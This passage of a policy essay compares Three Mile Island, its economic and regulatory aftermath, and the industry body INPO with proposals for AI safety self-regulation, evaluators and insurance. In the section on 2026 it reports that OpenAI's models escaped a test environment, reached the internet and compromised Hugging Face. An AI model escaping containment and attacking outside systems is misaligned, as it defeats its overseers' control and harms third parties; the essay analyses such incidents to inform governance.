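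Borrowing also became expensive, with interest rates peaking at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981. High rates hurt a nuclear plant more than most investments because the owner spends most of the money years before selling any electricity. Some builders had started work with as little as 10 percent of the design finished. A 1978 law opened the market to independent power companies, whose investors had to bear the cost of overruns that a utility could pass on to its customers.

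Tighter regulation was a cause too, but much of it came before the accident. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) dates the turning point to about 1970. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to prepare its own environmental impact statements. Construction permit reviews took an average of 14 months before the ruling and 33 months for applications filed afterwards. The ruling can't account for the whole increase, since reviews had begun to lengthen in the late 1960s.

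The accident made things worse for plants already under construction. The NRC stopped licensing until February 1980 while its staff worked on the emergency and reviewed the rules. Reactors begun in 1973 and 1974 took unusually long to build. Koomey and Hultman suggest that these reactors may have been far enough along for the new requirements to force expensive changes, though they consider the evidence only suggestive. They also point out that costs rose in France, Germany and Britain without a comparable accident.

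### Can statistics separate the causes?

*Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) studied how much reactor capacity 31 countries started building each year from 1965 to 2009. The model predicts a country's new construction from its construction and energy use in the previous year, and from a variable for the years in which an accident might still have an effect. In the United States, Three Mile Island had a large, statistically significant negative effect, while interest rates and inflation had no significant effect. Worldwide, Three Mile Island had no detectable effect, but Chernobyl did.

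The American result is weaker evidence against Koomey and Hultman than it looks. The duration of the accident's effect in the model is whatever best fits the data, and for the United States that is from 1979 to the end of the sample in 2009. The variable therefore only separates the years before 1979 from those that followed, so it will also absorb the effect of anything else that changed around 1979 and stayed changed, such as a long glut of generating capacity. The data also omit the plants that utilities abandoned during construction after the accident, which are the ones most in dispute.

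Poberejsky and Gex tried to estimate how many reactors the United States would have built without the accident. They compared the real country with a "synthetic" one, a weighted mix of other countries whose reactor building had followed a similar path up to 1979. The synthetic United States has about 200 more reactors today than the real one.

This estimate is almost certainly too high. The comparison leaves out countries such as Belgium, Spain and Sweden that had also cut back, on the grounds that including them would contaminate it. But if some of these countries cut back for reasons unrelated to the accident, leaving them out biases the result toward countries that kept building, mainly France, Japan and the Soviet Union. The state ran the French and Soviet programs, and neither is much of a guide to what an American utility with too much capacity and 20 percent interest rates would have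 done.

The accident probably led utilities to abandon some half-built reactors and made it harder for the industry to recover. It did not stop new orders, because utilities had almost stopped placing them already. A recovery would have required utilities to start ordering again between the end of the glut, in the mid-1980s at the earliest, and Chernobyl in 1986, which is possible but seems unlikely.

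### A costly mistake or a success?

People who regard the slowdown as a mistake point out that the accident's health effects were tiny. Reason argues that a campaign of fearmongering "effectively killed" nuclear energy in the United States over an accident with no documented deaths or injuries. Air pollution from fossil fuels kills people every year, and Poberejsky and Gex estimate that without the accident the country could have avoided about 2.3 million premature deaths and 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions.

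Besides the 200 missing reactors, those totals assume that research would have continued at its earlier pace and made reactors about three times as powerful, so that nuclear plants would now supply about 94 percent of the country's electricity. The argument still holds on a smaller scale, because the additional air pollution killed some people wherever a utility dropped a reactor and burned coal instead.

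The opposing argument is that public pressure made the reactors safer. Benson found that reactors with longer operating license reviews later reported fewer minor safety incidents, with a 1 percent longer review associated with about 0.4 percent fewer incidents a month. This held after he adjusted for factors including the reactor's age and design, though he acknowledges that it does not prove that scrutiny caused the improvement. He also describes a 1979 study by Linda Cohen, which found that delays came mainly from the regulator's staff working through real safety questions. Hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of the 103 substantive objections raised by opponents of the plants.

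Both arguments can be right, because they concern different reactors. Scrutiny could have improved the plants that utilities finished while also helping to prevent others that would have replaced coal. How much credit or blame the public deserves depends on how many more plants would have gone ahead without its opposition. If weak demand was the main obstacle, that number is smaller than either side tends to assume. Terry Lodge, an antinuclear lawyer from Toledo, took this view of his own movement, saying, "We were gnats flying around the giant's head."

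Public opinion has since recovered. The *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) found that 77 percent of Americans favor nuclear energy, which matches the record. Bisconti has worked for the industry's trade association, and poll results on this subject depend heavily on wording. In polls after the accident, opposition to new plants varied by up to 40 percentage points depending on how much the question reassured people about safety. Still, wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large change since the 1980s.

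Even Three Mile Island may reopen. The accident did not damage the plant's other reactor, Unit 1, which went back into service in 1985 and closed on September 20, 2019, according to Physics Today. Exactly five years later, Microsoft announced a deal with the plant's owner, Constellation Energy, to restart Unit 1 by 2028 and power data centers, according to Undark's *Irony of Powering AI on Atomic Energy* (2024). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace puts the purchase at more than 800 megawatts. Federal money now supports the restart, which The New York Sun's *Trump, Bankrolling Three Mile Island Restart, Tests If Hunger for Energy Outweighs Atomic Fears* treats as a test of whether the industry has regained the public's trust. The project also shows how much demand matters, since it exists because a customer badly wants the electricity.

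### The forecast for AI

Writers on AI mostly use the simple version of the story. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, answers people who expect no serious response to an AI disaster because governments did so little about future pandemics after COVID-19. It argues that the public had nobody to punish for a virus but can blame a company for a reactor accident or an AI disaster. As evidence, it cites Three Mile Island, which it says led to regulation that made new American reactors hopelessly uneconomical.

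The point about blame is a good one, and the polls on Metropolitan Edison support it. The history is much weaker. Readers of the post raised other objections in the comments:

- Experts might disagree for a year about whether an AI had caused the disaster at all, and by then it would no longer be news.
- Small accidents are likelier than large ones and might produce no response.
- Congress could write rules that accidentally prohibit useful safety work.
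- Research could move abroad or continue in secret.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the same history to argue for safety measures that would protect the industry. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) warns that one large disaster could turn the public against AI and let China move ahead. The full version, in Just Security, recommends keeping the government's AI Safety Institute, setting up a central system for reporting AI incidents, and agreeing in advance on who does what in a crisis.

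These proposals are sensible, but CNAS overstates the precedent. It associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. Csereklyei found no worldwide effect, but an earlier study by Matthew Fuhrmann did find one, so the question is open. A disputed estimate is a poor basis for a forecast about a different technology, and the proposals don't really need such a forecast. The unheeded warning from Davis-Besse shows that an incident reporting system would be worth having even if the public never reacted.

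The accident better supports narrower expectations about a warning shot. Opinion can move within days, even when most people do not understand the technology, and contradictory statements from officials make it move faster. People can draw on earlier fiction and news coverage to understand the event. The amount of physical harm is a poor guide to the reaction. Three Mile Island frightened the country without clearly injuring anyone, and Csereklyei found no clear relationship between a capital city's distance from Chernobyl and how long its country held back from building reactors after that accident.

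After Three Mile Island, Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power that led to a decision to phase it out by 2010. Daniel Nohrstedt, whose research Csereklyei summarizes, concluded that there would have been no referendum without the accident, but that party leaders' short-term interests did much to bring it about. The government then loaded fuel into new reactors. Anyone hoping to use an AI accident to pass good laws should probably draft them beforehand, and should not assume that a promise made in the first months will last.

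### The evidence from 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, gained unauthorized access to the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CNAS called the accident a "warning shot" and described it as the first publicly known incident of its kind.

The incident had little of what made Three Mile Island frightening to ordinary people. Families did not have to decide whether to evacuate, nobody spent a week waiting to learn whether something would explode, and the damage was to computer systems that most people never see. In 1979 a presidential commission with subpoena power investigated the accident at Three Mile Island. The company responsible for the recent incident announced it itself in July 2026, which was better conduct than Metropolitan Edison's but also let the company give the first account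 of what happened.

The AI industry kept investing. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, and Fortune reported in October 2026 that they planned to spend as much as $740 billion that year. This is a weak test of the forecast, because utilities also went on finishing reactors for a decade after 1979. Companies that have already signed contracts and started building do not stop quickly, so new orders would show a change in companies' plans sooner than total spending would.

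On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). These votes were not the predicted backlash, because opponents mainly complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. They would have had the same complaints if OpenAI's models had never left their test environment.

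A closer parallel is the local opposition to nuclear plants that existed before the Three Mile Island accident. In a Harris poll of October 1978, most Americans supported building more plants but did not want one in their own community. Such opposition could delay reactors. Benson found that reactors took longer to get an operating license where state governments took a larger part in the proceedings. Local resistance could similarly slow AI by making data centers harder to build, whatever people think about the risk of an AI escaping control.

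Pollsters could tell whether the July incident changed opinion of AI only if they had asked the same question shortly before and shortly after July 21, as Harris did about nuclear power. They would also need to compare people who live near a planned data center with people who do not. The incident would be a plausible cause if opinion worsened equally in both groups, but a change mainly near the building sites would be better explained by the data centers' local effects.

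## INPO and the proposals for an AI equivalent

Within months of the accident, the utilities founded INPO on their own initiative, and they still fund it. Its supporters credit it with making American reactors much safer, and several writers have proposed a similar body for AI.

### Why the utilities agreed to police each other

After Three Mile Island, the utilities realized that another accident anywhere could ruin them all, however well each ran its own plants. The title of Joseph Rees's standard study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to this predicament.

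The utilities already shared liability for each other's accidents under a 1975 amendment to the Price-Anderson Act, which governs nuclear liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) explains that if an accident costs more than the responsible utility's insurance covers, all the other reactor owners have to pay a share of the rest. But this alone did not lead them to form a joint safety body. Trout notes that the payments fall due only after a disaster, and that the utilities started policing each other only after they had experienced one.

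In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, credits William Lee of Duke Power with leading the effort to create the organization. Ellis says utilities were given an ultimatum to join, although no law required membership.

A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to hide bad news. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that other plant owners pressed the two to settle, and they abruptly did.

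### How INPO works

INPO had about 360 staff and a budget of $81.6 million in 2007, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). About a third of its technical staff were on loan, mostly from utilities. Roughly every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people, including experienced operators from other companies, visits each plant. They watch the crew handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and management, and judge the plant by standards often higher than the NRC's.

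The team then grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). The utility's chief executive hears the grade in private, but Rees describes how INPO's president also showed the grades, by company name, at an annual meeting of chief executives. Executives with badly run plants had to sit among peers whose own businesses those plants put at risk.

The written reports are confidential, and members avoid using them in lawsuits. This probably makes it easier for a plant's staff to admit mistakes. If a utility does not respond, INPO can go to the utility's board of directors and eventually suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member. Suspension would make it hard for a utility to get insurance, because the industry's jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), requires INPO membership. NEIL also considers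 the reports when it sets premiums.

A separate board accredits each plant's training, and no more than two of its five sitting members may come from utilities. In 2006 it renewed 148 of 160 programs and put the other 12, at two plants, on probation. The NRC accepts this accreditation as a way of meeting its own training requirements.

INPO also passes warnings from one plant to the others, a job that nobody had when Bert Dunn's warning about Davis-Besse stalled in 1978. Plants send it more than 2,000 reports of operating experience a year, about as many as the NRC was receiving when Perrow argued that nobody could act on them all. INPO's analysts pick out the events that matter to other plants and send out recommendations. On the next visit, inspectors check whether the plant has acted on the most important recommendations.

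### Peach Bottom

Rees uses the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to show how much INPO depends on the NRC. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a January 1988 letter to a director of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf (Austin 1988).

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline at the plant. A year later they gave it a 5, and Pate told the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low." TMIA, a local watchdog group, says the inspectors listed 431 shortfalls. Pate found the company's managers defensive. After a visit in October 1986, the plant's grade improved from 5 to 4.

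The NRC also knew that the plant was badly run. It imposed a $200,000 penalty in June 1986, and its chairman met privately with the chief executive that November. But the plant kept running until March 31, 1987, when the NRC ordered it to shut down after a tip that operators were sleeping on duty. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that they had been doing so for at least five months. Witnesses later told the company's investigators about video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

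Philadelphia Electric at first treated this as a problem with the plant's staff. In August 1987, Pate told a committee of its directors that nothing fundamental had changed at headquarters. The next month, INPO's inspectors found many of the old problems and gave the plant another rating of 5. Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO got the chief executive and the chief operating officer fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC. But Austin openly sent the NRC at least one copy of Pate's letter.

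The NRC also fined the company $1.25 million, its largest fine up to that time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The NRC approved a restart in 1989.

INPO's inspectors saw the trouble more than two years before the shutdown, which is evidence that the visits worked. Peer pressure was much less effective. A chief executive could tolerate the lowest possible grade until the NRC closed the plant, and INPO's criticism had serious consequences only when the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen. Other utilities were more responsive. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, Ellis told a federal commission in 2010 that during its first 15 years INPO had persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay their start-up until they fixed specific safety problems.

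### The safety record

American plants have improved greatly since INPO began. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year. By 2007 the median was above 91 percent. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about six per plant each year to none at most plants. Workers' collective radiation dose and the industrial accident rate both fell to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

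These are INPO's own figures, and it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. All the utilities joined at the start, so there is no group of American plants outside INPO to compare them with. The NRC was tightening its rules and placing resident inspectors at plants during the same years. Owners also had a strong financial reason to avoid shutdowns. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites an INPO executive who said that a simple shutdown costs about $10 million. It also describes a 1998 MIT study that modeled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. INPO very likely helped, but the evidence doesn't justify crediting it with the whole change.

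The most serious evidence against INPO comes from Davis-Besse, the plant that had the 1977 incident. In 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the cooling water. INPO calls this a "defining moment" and blames a neglected safety culture. It responded with recommendations that every American plant carried out. But it also reported in 2007 that no plant had received a 5, the lowest grade, for more than a decade, so Davis-Besse didn't get one either while the acid was eating the lid or after workers found the hole. The NRC's inspectors had missed the corrosion too.

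The problem recurred even at Peach Bottom. In 2008 the NRC issued a finding over security officers who had been sleeping on duty there, again with managers' knowledge, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

INPO keeps its grades secret, which makes all this harder to judge. People living near Peach Bottom in 1986 could not look up the plant's grade, and outsiders still cannot check whether INPO grades plants fairly. Publishing the grades might make plant staff less frank with inspectors, but the public has to trust INPO's judgment that this risk justifies the secrecy.

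### The start-ups of 2026

INPO is now having trouble recruiting new companies. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's supplier program. Several others said they might join later. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit while the NRC was still working out how to oversee very small reactors.

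TerraPower became a full member of INPO on July 21, the first advanced reactor developer to do so (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). It is building a plant in Wyoming, so it will soon be an operator. Most of the developers that haven't joined have only designs so far. They have less to lose from an accident than a utility with billions invested in working reactors, though an accident at one of their plants could harm the utilities just as much.

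The NRC plans to inspect plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and describes INPO's reviews as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." That may be true, but Peach Bottom is a reason to worry about relying on INPO while weakening the regulator that backs it.

### What the AI proposals take from INPO

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons for AI from aviation and four from nuclear power. It argues that voluntary safety bodies can make good use of the expertise inside AI companies without overburdening them. It makes five recommendations for industry groups and two for national regulators.

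In October 2026, Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* argued that the largest AI companies are hostages of one another too. If one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow, and if one releases a dangerous model without proper safeguards, the others may take it as permission. Bhardwaj wants them to regulate themselves before an accident discredits them.

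But AI companies depend on each other in a different way from the utilities that created INPO. A careless utility did not take customers from a careful one, so the careful one had good reason to make it improve. A careless AI company may win customers by releasing its model first, which tempts its rivals to cut corners too. Trout describes a shared-reputation problem closer to the nuclear one, in which one developer could cause an "AI Three Mile Island" and leave its competitors to bear much of the harm. Trout adds that good intentions would not solve this, because the more companies act independently, the more likely it is that one of them will wrongly decide that a dangerous system is safe.

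### Three AI arrangements compared with INPO

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, outwardly resembles INPO the most. It runs a safety research fund, helps its members share information, and has groups working on biological, cyber and nuclear risks. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* draws on interviews and workshops with experts at the member companies. INPO writes guidelines in a similar way, but then sends people to check whether plants follow them. Trout thinks the Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

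On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing": internal controls, a dedicated internal oversight team, independent outside audits, and supervision by the board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding," while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start."

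Critics of the pact mostly object that nobody can enforce it. Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, asks who will police the companies. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. A company that chooses its auditor and the auditor's questions can pass an audit without learning much. The internal layers of oversight depend on executives heeding warnings. Basu notes that the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

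The newest and most substantial arrangement embeds outside evaluators in AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

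| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who takes part** | Every US nuclear utility | Member companies | Six companies | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| **Who inspects** | INPO staff and operators from other utilities | Nobody | Outside auditors | METR and others |
| **Common grades** | 1 to 5 | None | None announced | None |
| **Pressure to improve** | Fellow executives, insurer, possible suspension | Persuasion | Moral commitment | Published criticism |
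| **Federal licensing agency behind it** | NRC | None | None | None |

The evaluators are more open than INPO because they can publish their findings. In November, METR wrote that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help others speed up their research. Companies also let the evaluators in by agreement and can presumably decline to renew it, whereas a utility that refused to let INPO in would put its insurance at risk.

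### Do INPO's conditions hold for AI?

Ellis doubts that other industries can easily copy INPO. He lists four advantages the utilities had: a single accident that changed the whole industry, regional markets with little competition, nearly identical technology, and no trade secrets to protect from each other. AI companies have none of these to the same degree. The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's models was alarming, but it did not threaten to put the other companies out of business.

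Competition is the most serious difference, though the utilities' experience suggests it need not prevent self-regulation from working. After electricity deregulation made some of them competitors, they kept sharing safety information while keeping costs and marketing data private. AI companies could do the same for some subjects, such as a method that a model used to escape a test. It would be harder when an inspector needs to see how a company trained a model to judge whether it is safe, because rivals would want the same information. AI companies therefore could probably not allow visits by competitors' engineers, which are central to INPO's method. Independent evaluators are a reasonable substitute, and METR's presence at both Anthropic and OpenAI gives it some of INPO's ability to compare companies.

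Grading would also be difficult. INPO's inspectors know what a well-run reactor looks like because they have seen dozens. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that AI capabilities change so quickly that audits before release have no fixed target, and that experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than in aviation or medicine. Grades for how well companies handle incidents and internal warnings would be easier to compare than grades for model safety.

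The AI industry's small size does give it one advantage. Six companies signed the accord, while INPO deals with more than two dozen utilities. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that when the federal commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill proposed an INPO for offshore drilling, the obstacles included too many companies, varied technology and worries about proprietary techniques.

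The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling also warned against letting a lobby group set safety standards. It found that the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobbyist, had produced standards that almost any operator could meet, and that the government then copied many of them into its own rules. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, and an AI equivalent would need the same restriction, especially while Congress is still deciding what the law should be.

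More important than any of this, no federal agency licenses AI models, whereas a utility cannot run a reactor without the NRC's permission. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes one proposal to change that, which would borrow the nuclear principle of "affirmative safety" and require a developer to show that certain risks are below a set threshold. Without a regulator that can withhold permission, an AI company in Philadelphia Electric's position could keep operating.

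### Putting force behind self-regulation

Trout proposes that the government require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one company that they own together. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer of its own. The joint insurer could inspect its members and charge careless ones more, and members could vote on how it was run. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and so has an interest in the idea, but the proposal does address the weakness of the 1975 law, because developers would pay premiums before an accident. The main difficulty is pricing, since insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to work from, and premiums based on guesses might not reward the right precautions.

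The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) draws the broader conclusion that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. American finance already has such a system in the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by brokerage firms that writes rules for them, inspects them and fines them. Firms that deal with the public generally have to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI body on this model could punish a member without waiting for peer pressure to work. It would still make mistakes. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a FINRA member while he was running the largest Ponzi scheme in history.

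Federal supervision would also help with antitrust law, which makes competitors wary of agreeing to delay a product, even for safety. Some critics think competitors should be wary of such agreements. Doctorow (2026) argues in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products* that the big AI companies talk about superintelligence because they want the government to excuse them from competing with each other. Matt Stoller argues in nuclear-news' *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) that letting the companies decide how they are governed is the more immediate danger, and that ordinary law on negligence and fraud could manage the risks.

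These critics are right that a safety body could become a cartel. But negligence law mostly acts after someone has been hurt, so it cannot replace inspections. A narrow exemption from antitrust law would be safer than a general one. Companies could share incident reports and agree on tests without approval, but they would need a regulator's approval for any joint decision to delay or block a product. The reasons would be published so that smaller competitors could object.
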